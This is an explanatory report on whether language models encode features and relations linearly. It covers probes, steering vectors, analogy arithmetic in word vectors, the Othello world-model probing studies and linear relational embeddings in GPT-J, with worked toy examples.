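# How far language models encode relations and structured knowledge linearly

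## What does it mean for a language model to represent something linearly?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It represents the words of the text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers have found that these vectors often have a simple geometry, in which position along one fixed direction can show whether a text is in French or whether a film review is favourable. The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases to the claim that a model encodes features of its input as directions in its activation space, the space in which the vectors lie.

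An early version of the idea appeared in 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that in an early network the vector for "king" differed from the vector for "queen" in nearly the same way as "man" differed from "woman". Elhage and colleagues gave the hypothesis its current wording in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Lee, Canby and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Much of that work assumes the hypothesis without testing it. In a 2023 talk, *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, Veitch called it "widely believed folk wisdom" and described giving up the question of whether it was true in order to find out what it meant.

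### From text to hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens to the current token's vector, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token's vector separately and adds its output to that vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, or activation. By the middle of the model, the hidden state of "Paris" in "She moved to Paris" reflects the words before it as well as the word itself.

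After the last layer comes the unembedding step, which turns the final hidden state into a prediction. The model has one unembedding vector for every token in its vocabulary. It takes the dot product of the hidden state with each of them (multiply the matching entries, then add up the results), and a function called softmax converts these scores into probabilities. With λ(x) for the final hidden state of a text x and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of a token y, the probability that y comes next is

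P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

### Reading a feature with a dot product

In this report, a feature is any property or concept of the input that a study tries to find in the hidden states or change by editing them. A direction is a fixed vector in activation space. A feature is one-dimensionally linear if the hidden state's position along a single direction gives the feature's value.

A toy model might have hidden states with three numbers instead of thousands, and its direction for "this text is in French" might be d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). If a token in a French sentence has the hidden state (2, 1, −3), its dot product with d is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × (−3) = 2. If a token in an English sentence has the hidden state (−1, −0.5, −3), the same calculation gives −1. We can then sort tokens by language by checking whether the dot product is above zero, which indicates French, or below zero, which indicates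 English. The third number doesn't affect the dot product, so it can represent something else.

Researchers can also use the same direction to change the model's behavior. Adding 3d to the English state gives (0.8, 1.9, −3), and the reading rises from −1 to 2, the value for the French token. If the later layers rely on this direction, the model will tend to continue in French. A vector added this way is called a steering vector.

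In a real model, nobody knows d beforehand, so researchers usually train a linear probe to find it. They collect hidden states at one layer from texts whose language they know, and fit weights w and a number b so that w · h + b is positive for the French texts and negative for the others. High accuracy on texts not used for fitting shows that a linear function can recover the feature from that layer.

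Researchers usually write facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Miles Davis, plays, trumpet). The relation "plays" links different musicians to different instruments, so a single reading along a direction cannot represent it. A model represents a relation linearly if one affine map, Ws + b, takes the vector s of any suitable subject to a vector for its object. Here W is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. When W is the identity matrix, the map only adds b, as in the step from "king" to "queen".

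Many practical tools depend on this geometry. Developers can monitor a model in use for deception or harmful requests with a linear probe, which takes little compute. Steering vectors change a model's tone, or how readily it refuses, without retraining. Several methods for editing facts treat a weight matrix as a linear store that maps a subject's vector to a vector for what the model will recall about it. They then change the matrix so that it gives a different result for that one subject. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of methods for reading and steering hidden states, treats the linear representation hypothesis as the theoretical foundation of the whole field. These tools can fail without any visible sign if a feature lies along a curve, or if the model doesn't use the direction that a probe found.

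### Some features, or all of them?

Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out in 2024 that the standard wording leaves open how many features it covers. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* distinguishes a weak form, which covers "some or many" of the features a network uses, from a strong form, which covers "all (or the vast majority of)" them. Lee and colleagues define the strong form as covering all features, so one clear exception is enough to refute it. One such exception is that some models arrange the days of the week on a circle, so no single direction gives the day. The weak form has plenty of supporting examples, but no result could count against it, because its defender can always reply that the feature in question was not one of the "some".

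Smith also had a more general reason for doubt, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is that a system can act on a piece of knowledge without containing anything that represents it. A chess program may move its knights correctly because many small circuits together produce that behaviour, with no vector for the rule. Smith later thought the essay's title should have called the strong feature hypothesis wrong outright, meaning the version in which every direction also has a single meaning that people can understand. Smith remained sceptical of the claim about directions alone, but was less sure.

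Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), distinguished two other claims that the usual wording combines. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that the vectors of features present together add, and a feature's vector gets longer as the feature becomes more intense. Olah thinks the additive property is much more fundamental. A circular representation of the weekdays refutes the first claim, but its vectors can still add to those of other features. If addition failed, much of the research on the inside of networks would have to go "back to the drawing board".

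### Parallel differences, probes and interventions

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) identifies at least three things researchers have meant by "linear representation". In the subspace version, the differences between the vectors for matched pairs of words all point the same way. For example, the difference between "queen" and "king" is parallel to the difference between "woman" and "man". In the measurement version, a linear probe can recover the concept. In the intervention version, adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing others.

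They then proved that, at the final layer, the versions hang together. The link from parallel differences to probes takes one line. Suppose the next word is certain to be either "king" or "queen". In the ratio of the two probabilities the normalising factor of the softmax cancels, which leaves

log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = λ(x) · (γ("queen") − γ("king")).

The right-hand side is a linear reading of the hidden state. If all male–female pairs share a direction, that direction predicts the choice between the words in every pair, up to a positive factor that varies by pair. A trained probe may not find the same vector. If the French texts in its training data were mostly about men, the probe would use maleness as a sign of French, while the difference between word vectors would not reflect that correlation.

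Intervention uses a second vector, which lies in the space of hidden states. One example is the vector obtained by subtracting the state for "He is the monarch of England" from the state for "She is the monarch of England". Park and colleagues proved that adding this vector raises the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of a French word against its English counterpart. The proof covers concepts that can vary independently, which they call causally separable. Sex and language are causally separable because each combination has its own word ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). The shifts from English to French and from English to Russian are not, because a word cannot change into both languages at once.

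Each concept thus has two vectors, one among the unembeddings and one among the hidden states, and ordinary geometry gives no way to match them because training does not fix the angles between vectors. If all unembedding vectors are multiplied by an invertible matrix and all final hidden states by the transpose of its inverse, every score λ(x) · γ(y) stays the same, and so do the predictions, but the angles between word vectors can change. Park and colleagues therefore chose a different inner product, under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. They estimated it as γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. Under this "causal inner product", the two vectors of a concept coincide, so researchers can build a steering vector from pairs of words.

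Experiments on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model found such directions for a range of concepts, and the directions for separable concepts were roughly perpendicular. The perpendicularity is weaker evidence than it seems, because random vectors in high dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and rescaling by the covariance can make them more so, as Satvik Golechha and coauthors later showed, according to Lee and colleagues. The algebra of the log-odds does not depend on this finding, but it does depend on the softmax, so it covers only the last layer. Most experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

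### Stored linearly, readable linearly

The direction along which a model writes a feature can differ from the direction along which to read it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore defines linear storage and linear readability separately. A layer stores features linearly if its hidden state is a weighted sum, z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is its representation vector. The features are linearly readable if each also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the hidden state returns zᵢ, up to a small error ε.

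Their illustration has two features, "cat" and "happy", in two dimensions. Using invented numbers, let the representation vector of "cat" be (1, 0) and that of "happy" be (1, 1). A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 3 has the hidden state (5, 3). Its dot product with the representation vector of "cat" is 5, which combines the strengths of both features. The probe vector (1, −1) gives 2, the correct strength for "cat", because it is perpendicular to the vector for "happy". A readable feature needs a probe vector roughly perpendicular to the representation vectors of the other features, but the representation vectors themselves may overlap a great deal.

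In two dimensions, two such features are readable unless their vectors are parallel. When a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, which Elhage and colleagues named superposition, each active feature unavoidably disturbs the readings of others a little. Let m be the number of features, k the largest number active in any one text, and d the number of dimensions. If the features may be read by any method, classical results on compressed sensing guarantee that d of the order of k log(m/k) suffices. If they may be read only by dot products, Garg and colleagues proved that d of the order of k² log m suffices and that d of the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary. Doubling the number of active features thus roughly doubles the required width when any method is allowed and roughly quadruples it when only dot products are.

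The square arises because the leaks add up. With k features active, keeping each leak below ε/k guarantees that the total error stays below ε. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow like (k/ε)². It grows only logarithmically with the number of features. This favors the hypothesis, because a layer can hold exponentially more readable features than it has dimensions, provided few of them are active at once. The guarantee is worst-case and covers every combination of k features. A real model might need fewer dimensions if the combinations that cause the largest errors never occur in text.

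We add a steering vector to a hidden state, whereas we take the dot product of a probe with the hidden state. Both are lists of d numbers, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, warn against treating them as the same kind of thing. Suppose we double the first coordinate of a simple network's two-dimensional hidden state and adjust the later weights so that the network still computes exactly what it did before. The steering vector (1, 1) must then become (2, 1) to have the same effect, and the probe (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. Their cosine similarity, a common measure of whether two directions agree, drops from 1 to 0.8.

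Mathematicians call a collection of such reversible rewritings a group, and they call the way it changes the vectors the group's action. Yao and colleagues want every claim about a representation to state which rewritings count as mere changes of description, what kind of object the feature is, which procedure finds it, and what property it is supposed to have. They treat the linear representation hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in these respects. They agree that the angles in a trained model's particular weights are facts about that model, but add that such a finding has to recur across training runs before it counts as a fact about anything beyond the one run.

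### Mine and yours on the Othello board

A dispute about a model trained on the board game Othello showed how much depends on the choice of feature. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles, flipping any of the opponent's discs they enclose. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on transcripts of such games, with each move as a token. They gave the model neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training on 20 million random legal games, it still predicted legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%.

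Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the hidden states whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of the tiles wrong at every layer. Non-linear probes, which were small neural networks, reduced the error to 1.7%. The model therefore seemed to encode the board non-linearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same model and changed the labels. Their linear probes had to tell the current player's discs ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"). The accuracies, in per cent, came out as follows:

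| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a separate study of Othello models, linear probes for "mine" and "yours" did almost equally well, with accuracies of 90.8% to 99.5% depending on the layer.

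If you know whose turn it is, labelling discs "black" and "white" gives the same information as labelling them "mine" and "yours". Black discs are "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even moves. But converting between the two sets of labels requires multiplication. If mine is +1 and yours is −1, and an odd move is +1 and an even move is −1, then the product of the two numbers gives the disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white. No weighted sum of the two numbers can reproduce it. The accuracy of the failed linear colour probes is consistent with this. About 53% of tiles are empty in Li and colleagues' data, so a probe that identified every empty tile and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 76%, close to the linear colour probes' actual accuracy.

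### What a testable claim has to fix

Lee and colleagues conclude from cases like this one that whether the linear representation hypothesis is true is a well-defined question only for a given model M, location l in the model (usually a layer), feature f, and distribution D from which the dataset's texts come. A claim must also be about either how the model forms a representation or how it uses one.

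Formation is about whether the feature is there to read. In their definition, a model represents a feature linearly at l over D if there are a matrix W and a vector b such that

E [ℓ(W emb(x) + b, y(x))] ≤ ε, for texts x drawn from D.

Here emb(x) is the hidden state of the text x at location l, y(x) is the true value of the feature, ℓ is a penalty for wrong answers, ε is a tolerance, and E is the average. The formula means that a single affine map recovers the feature across all texts with an average error no larger than ε. For the Othello model at layer 4, if D is the held-out games, ℓ is the share of wrong tiles and ε is 0.02, the claim holds for "mine, yours, empty" (an error of about 0.01) and fails for "black, white, empty" (0.25). The formula also covers relations if y(x) is the object's vector.

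A model uses a representation if the rest of its computation depends on what the probe reads. To test this, researchers change the hidden state and check whether the output changes as it would if the feature itself had changed. Nanda and colleagues did this on 1,000 positions. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer to flip one disc, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues' more laborious method, which adjusts the hidden state step by step with a non-linear probe, left 0.12. The model therefore uses these directions, though it may also rely on something else. In the second half of a game, it often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly, which suggests some shortcut.

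Under this definition, researchers choose the tolerance, so two people can look at the same accuracy and disagree about whether the feature is linear. But the definition does rule out using a linear result for one feature as evidence that another feature with the same name is linear. For example, "gender" in Park and colleagues' work is the change from "king" to "queen" at the last layer of LLaMA-2, while in Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet it is a bias that shows in sentences about nurses, read from a middle layer.

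## Can analogies be solved by adding and subtracting vectors?

An offset is the difference between two word vectors, such as "woman" minus "man". If the offset from "man" to "woman" equals the offset from "king" to "queen", the four vectors form a parallelogram, and arithmetic can answer "man is to woman as king is to what?". We take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman" and look for the word nearest to the result. The psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed this as a model of how people solve analogies in 1973, and found that it worked well for a small set of animal words. Forty years later, Mikolov and colleagues applied it to vectors that a network had learned from text.

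### The method and its scoring

Suppose five words have these invented vectors: man (1, 1, 3), woman (1, 2, 3), king (5, 1, 1), queen (5, 4, 1) and castle (4, 1, 5). The offset from "man" to "woman" is (0, 1, 0), and adding it to "king" gives (5, 2, 1). No word has exactly that vector, so we need a measure of closeness. The usual one is cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For "queen" it is

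(5 × 5 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 1) / (√30 × √42) ≈ 0.96.

The nearest word to king − man + woman is "king" itself, with a similarity score of 0.98, because the offset woman − man is too short to move the result far from "king". "Castle" scores 0.76, "woman" 0.59 and "man" 0.55.

The standard test avoids this outcome by removing the three input words from the candidates, after which "queen" ranks first. But "queen" would also have ranked first without the offset, because it is closer to "king" (0.89) than "castle" is (0.77). A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the offset contributed anything. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) made this criticism and proposed simple baselines to check for the problem. When the input words stayed among the candidates, accuracy dropped to about zero. For plurals, returning the nearest neighbour of the singular noun got about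 70% of the answers right.

### The early record

The first tests used static word vectors, which give a word the same vector wherever it appears. *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) introduced a widely used method for learning such vectors from how often words occur near each other. According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe vectors scored 75% on the early analogy tests but less than 30% on BATS, the Bigger Analogy Test Set. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced BATS to test which relations could be handled by adding and subtracting vectors. This approach failed on relations that are not one-to-one, such as the one from a country to its official language.

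Even the first test set, which Mikolov and colleagues had compiled, contained large differences between relations. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, trained word vectors on Wikipedia and measured the accuracy of each of its 14 relations, with the input words excluded. Seven of them show the range:

| Relation | Example | Median co-occurrences of a pair | Accuracy |
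|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a well-known country | Athens, Greece | 3,436.5 | 95.4% |
| Nationality | Brazil, Brazilian | 3,147 | 91.8% |
| Comparative | big, bigger | 194.5 | 87.2% |
| Family | uncle, aunt | 1,855 | 83.6% |
| Opposite | likely, unlikely | 49 | 55.4% |
| Adverb | amazing, amazingly | 46 | 50.0% |
| Currency | Algeria, dinar | 19 | 9.2% |

Frequent pairs generally did better, but comparatives reached 87% with far fewer co-occurrences than the family words.

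### When word statistics produce parallel offsets

Ethayarajh and colleagues also worked out what a text must look like for offsets to be parallel. Their argument covers GloVe and the main word2vec method, the one they trained on Wikipedia. This method learns two vectors for each word: x for the word itself, and x_c for when it appears in the context of another word. If training fits the text perfectly, then for any words x and w

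x · w_c = log [p(x, w) / (p(x) p(w))] − log k.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, which measures how much more often the two words occur together than chance would predict. The number k is a training setting. Writing the equation for "king" and for "queen" and subtracting one from the other gives

(king − queen) · w_c = log [p(w | king) / p(w | queen)].

Suppose the ratio of how often "he" appears near "king" to how often it appears near "queen" equals the same ratio for "man" and "woman", and that this is true of every other word in the vocabulary. Then the offsets king − queen and man − woman have the same dot product with every context vector. If the context vectors span the whole space, the two offsets must be identical. Pennington and colleagues conjectured this link between ratios and offsets, and Ethayarajh and colleagues proved it for word2vec vectors that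 fit the text exactly.

A second result makes the theory easier to test. It uses a modified measure, csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y), and needs stronger assumptions, including that a word's two vectors are the same up to a common scale. Under these assumptions, the squared distance between two words decreases linearly as their csPMI rises. If all pairs in a relation share the same offset, they are the same distance apart and so must have the same csPMI. In the Wikipedia vectors, relations whose pairs varied more in csPMI had lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 across the 14 relations. The predicted line between csPMI and squared distance fit less closely (a correlation of 0.50), so the assumptions hold only roughly. The theory also predicts that analogies will work less well for words with several meanings. For example, "open is to closed as high is to low" makes sense to a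 reader, but the statistics of "high" and "open" combine all of their senses.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that the parallelograms persist even when all the word pairs of a relation are removed from the corpus. This suggests that the method does not depend on "king" and "queen" appearing together. The ratio argument is consistent with this finding, because "king" and "queen" each occur near thousands of other words, and those co-occurrences still reflect the difference between them.

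### Adding an offset inside a transformer

In a transformer, the hidden state of a word depends on the text before it, so "king" has no single vector to add or subtract. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for an offset that the model itself adds. They gave GPT2-Medium, a 24-layer model, a prompt that named Mogadishu as the capital of Somalia and then asked for the capital of Poland. They applied the unembedding step after every layer to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. From layer 15 to layer 18 the top word was "Poland". It changed to "Warsaw" at layer 19, when that layer's MLP added its output to the hidden state, and stayed "Warsaw" from then on.

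They then saved this MLP's output vector from a single prompt about Poland and tried it on other countries. The new prompts were nonsense, such as the words "table mug free China" over and over, so nothing in them suggested capitals. In layers 18 to 23, they replaced the MLPs' outputs with the saved vector. They did the same with separate vectors for capitalising a word and putting a verb into the past tense. The correct word became the top prediction in 21.3% of cases for capitals, 53.5% for capitalisation and 7.8% for the past tense.

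These rates are low for a method that supposedly explains how the model recalls capitals, though the right capital rose on average from about tenth place to third. In about 37% of the capital cases the vector had no real effect, and for Armenia it produced "Vienna". However, the replacement removed anything the six MLPs would have computed from the particular country, so one fixed vector was enough for about a fifth of the countries without that computation. In GPT-J, a larger model, the same procedure worked well for capitalisation but only weakly for the other two tasks.

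Merullo and colleagues also examined tasks in which several subjects can share an object, namely identifying the kind an animal belongs to, a person's nationality and a country's official language. In these tasks the subject did not become the model's top prediction in the middle layers, so the pattern that precedes the addition was missing. GPT2-Medium still answered more than 70% of the nationality and language questions correctly, which suggests that it found those answers in another way. The MLPs also mattered much less when the model could copy the answer from the prompt. Removing 24 of them from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, lowered accuracy on a task about the colours of objects by 17% when the answer was in the prompt, and by 73% when the model had to capitalise it first.

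### Word pairs at the output

Park and colleagues tested offsets between LLaMA-2's unembedding vectors, which are fixed for each token and so resemble the older word vectors. They collected word pairs for 27 concepts, most of them from BATS. For each pair, they averaged the offsets of the concept's other pairs and measured how far the pair's own offset pointed along that average. Including the pair would have pulled the average towards its own offset. They compared the results with the offsets of 100,000 random word pairs.

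In 26 of the 27 concepts, including verb tenses, capitals and translations, the real pairs were much better aligned than the random ones. The exception was the relation from a thing to its part, such as "bus" and "seats". It was tested on only 13 pairs, because Park and colleagues used only single-token words. The test is also easier than solving an analogy, because an offset can point in roughly the right direction without ending near the right word. For example, the relation from a thing to its colour passed, although many things are black.

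Proietti and Lenci (2025), in *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs*, repeated the test on a much larger collection of parts and wholes, and averaged the vectors of words that span several tokens. Between 69% and 73% of the offsets had a positive dot product with the general "part of" direction, while random pairs averaged zero. Only 10% to 14% scored higher than the best random pair. They then computed a separate direction for each of four kinds of object. The average dot products in the chat version of LLaMA-2 were as follows:

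| Pairs from | Vehicle direction | Mammal direction | Building direction | Bird direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 33 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Mammals | −2 | 34 | 4 | 9 |
| Buildings | −1 | 4 | 32 | −2 |
| Birds | −2 | 8 | 3 | 44 |

Proietti and Lenci conclude that the model has no general direction for "part of", only four separate ones for parts of vehicles, parts of birds and so on. Even these four may reflect the vehicles and birds themselves more than the relation of having parts. The 51 vehicle pairs came from just seven vehicles, so many of the offsets subtract the same vector and would align to some extent whatever the parts were.

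### Choosing the subspace

A hidden state also contains information that has nothing to do with the relation, such as a word's spelling. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, asked whether this information interfered with the arithmetic in Llama-2-7b. They put the same phrase before every word in a task, for example "She travelled to" before each city and country. Each attention head has a fixed matrix that determines what it copies from a hidden state. Feucht and colleagues summed the matrices of 80 heads that copy word meanings, and multiplied the hidden states by this sum before doing the arithmetic.

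For analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing, this raised accuracy from 47% on the raw hidden states to 80%. On capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model after seeing five examples. A second matrix, from heads that copy exact tokens, worked better for spelling changes such as "code" to "coding". Keeping only the 256 strongest of the matrix's 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy, so the useful information lies in a fairly small subspace.

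These scores are not directly comparable with the early ones. Limiting the candidates to words in the same task made the test easier, but wrong answers were often input words, which the older procedure excluded. In this test, one shared offset is enough for most capitals if we first choose the right subspace. It is not enough for relations in general, since accuracy was poor on many other tasks, including opposites and matching a national park to its state. All of these analogy experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, so whether the strongest models of 2026 rely on such offsets is an open question.

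There is also a theoretical reason to look at only part of the space. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) showed that two models can assign the same probabilities to every next token even though offsets are parallel in one model and not in the other. This can happen when the unembedding vectors occupy only some of the dimensions. Whatever the final hidden state contains in the other dimensions has no effect on the predictions, so it can distort a parallelogram in one model and not in the other. An invertible matrix cannot cause this difference, because it keeps equal offsets equal even though it changes angles. Marconato and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same predictions or in none.

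### Relations that no offset can represent

Better vectors cannot remove every failure, because some relations link several subjects to the same object. France and Germany, for example, both use the euro. If adding one offset r to either country gave exactly the vector for "euro", then France + r = Germany + r, and subtracting r from both sides leaves France = Germany. Adding r moves both countries by the same amount, so the distance between them does not change. A nearest-word search can still return "euro" for both if both results are closer to "euro" than to any other candidate, but this becomes harder as the subjects sharing an object become more varied. Ethayarajh and colleagues exclude such relations by defining an analogy as a transformation that can be undone.

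For the same reason, adding one vector cannot take a word to several different answers. A bus has seats and wheels, but bus + r is a single point, so it cannot equal both. Feucht and colleagues point out that opposites fail for a different reason. The same r would have to lead from "possible" to "impossible" and from "impossible" back to "possible", so r = −r, which is true only if r is zero.

Multiplying by a matrix before adding a vector can solve the problem with the euro. An affine map Ws + b sends France and Germany to the same object whenever W maps the difference between their vectors to zero. Experiments on relations therefore compare the full map with one that only adds b. An affine map doesn't solve the problem with the bus, because it still gives only one output for each subject.

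## Can a single linear map turn a subject into its object?

In 2001 Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed linear relational embedding, a scheme that represents each person or thing as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Multiplying a subject's vector by the relation's matrix gives the object's vector. Language models are not trained to follow this scheme, but Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) found in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* that for some relations they come close to it, if a fixed vector is also added. Their version of a linear relational embedding, or LRE, is an affine map Ws + b for each relation, which takes a subject's hidden state s to the state from which the model predicts the object.

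### Reading the map off the model

Given the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", a model that has learned the fact predicts "trumpet". Let s be the hidden state of the subject's last token ("Davis") after one of the middle layers. Let o be the final hidden state of the prompt's last token ("the"), which the unembedding step turns into a prediction. The layers in between compute o from s and the context c (the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation). We can write this computation as a function, o = F(s, c).

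F runs through many attention heads and MLPs, so it is not linear. But any smooth function is nearly linear close to a given point, and its Jacobian there gives the slope. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that says how much each number in o changes when we slightly change each number in s. If W is the Jacobian at a subject s₀, then for subjects near s₀

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀.

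Calculus guarantees this approximation only close to s₀. Hernandez and colleagues hypothesized that for some relations it holds for every suitable subject, so that a map computed from Miles Davis and a few others would also take the tuba player Carol Jantsch to "tuba". They computed W and b for eight subjects and averaged them. Each subject's prompt began with the facts about the other seven, which specified the relation. The average is a good estimate if F's deviations from a straight line cancel out across subjects. The method requires no training, because the derivatives come from the model itself.

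### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each hidden state is a pair of numbers (x, y), and the layers in between compute F(x, y) = (x², x + y). The two outputs are the scores for "trumpet" and "guitar", in that order. The Jacobian at (x, y) has rows (2x, 0) and (1, 1), and the bias is (−x², 0).

We estimate the map from two musicians, at (1, 2) and (3, 0). The Jacobians at these points have first rows (2, 0) and (6, 0), which average to (4, 0), and both have the second row (1, 1). The biases are (−1, 0) and (−9, 0), which average to (−5, 0). The LRE therefore sends (x, y) to (4x − 5, x + y).

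We try the LRE on a new subject, Miles Davis, at (2, 0). It gives (3, 2), and the true function gives (4, 2). The numbers differ, but "trumpet" scores highest in both, so the LRE makes the same prediction as the model. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the two predictions match.

We can also run the map backwards. Cat Stevens is at (1, 3), where the true function gives (1, 4) and the model predicts "guitar". To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, we need to change the output by (1, 4) − (4, 2) = (−3, 2). The inverse of W tells us which change to the subject should do this:

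Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o) = (−0.75, 2.75).

Adding it to the Miles Davis state gives (1.25, 2.75), which is near the Cat Stevens state but not identical to it. We then put this edited state into the real model, which gives (1.56, 4) and predicts "guitar". The causality score is the share of cases in which such an edit makes the chosen object the top prediction.

Inverting W is harder in a real model. Some directions in s hardly affect o, so W shrinks them almost to zero. If W shrinks a direction a thousandfold, its inverse makes any error along the corresponding direction in o′ − o a thousand times larger in the edit. Hernandez and colleagues therefore inverted W only along its strongest directions, keeping between 17 and 243 of them depending on the relation.

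### Why the slope needs correcting

The averaged W underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another. The actual change was about 2.5 times the predicted change for the sport an athlete plays, and more than four times for capitals. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiplied W by a constant β greater than 1, which gives LRE(s) = βWs + b.

They attribute the problem to layer normalisation, which rescales a hidden state to a standard size before it enters the next part of the model. This step maps (3, 4) and (6, 8) to the same vector, so its derivative is zero along the input vector's own direction. In a simplified version that just divides a vector by its length, the subjects (1, 0) and (0, 1) stay the same because both already have length 1, so the output changes by (−1, 1) from the first to the second. The derivative at (1, 0) is zero along the first coordinate, and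 the derivative at (0, 1) is zero along the second. Averaging them gives a predicted change of (−0.5, 0.5), which has the right direction but half the right size, so β = 2 would correct it exactly in this example.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, give another way to see what β does. They rescale the bias along with W, so that the map becomes

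average of F(sᵢ) + β × average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ),

where the sᵢ are the example subjects and Jᵢ is the Jacobian at each. The first term, which they call the anchor, is the same whatever the subject. If β is too small, the anchor dominates and the map returns much the same object for everyone. In GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model on which Hernandez and colleagues did most of their work, average faithfulness was 17% with β = 0, when the map ignores the subject altogether. It was 43% with β = 1 and 59% with β = 2.25, the value they used.

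### Forty-seven relations

The data covered more than 10,000 facts across 47 relations, including facts about people and places, common knowledge such as the colour of fruit, grammatical relations such as a verb's past tense, and stereotypes such as the gender associated with a profession. Hernandez and colleagues tested each map only on facts that the model itself completed correctly, and averaged the results over 24 random choices of the eight examples.

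For almost half of the relations, the LRE matched GPT-J's prediction for more than 60% of subjects. It reached 98% on comparatives ("big" to "bigger"), 95% on past tenses and 88% on capitals. Some of the high scores are less impressive because there were few possible objects. Twelve of the 22 relations above 60% had ten or fewer, and four of those had only two. But comparatives had 57 different objects and past tenses had 76, so easy guessing doesn't explain their scores.

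For other relations, linear maps failed almost completely. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried matched more than 6% of its answers at any layer. The LRE scored 7% for a person's father and 14% for a person's mother. GPT-J can retrieve these facts, so it must do so in a way that a single affine map does not capture.

Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE with four simpler methods:

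- The identity method applies the unembedding step directly to s.
- Translation adds to s the average difference between o and s, as in word analogies.
- Linear regression fits a map to the eight pairs of s and o.
- The last method computes an LRE from the subject's raw embedding, before any layer has processed it.

The LRE was the most faithful in every category of relation. Its advantage over regression is only weak evidence of linearity, because eight pairs are far too few to determine a matrix with millions of entries, whereas each Jacobian supplies a full matrix. The failure of translation doesn't contradict the results on analogies, because those experiments mostly compared vectors from the same layer. Here, one added vector would also have to account for everything that changes between a middle layer and the last one.

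The poor result for raw embeddings is more informative, because a map that works on the middle layers but fails on the embeddings must depend on something the early layers add. Earlier studies had concluded that these layers "enrich" a subject's hidden state with facts about the subject, so that the state for "Miles Davis" comes to include that he played the trumpet and where he was born.

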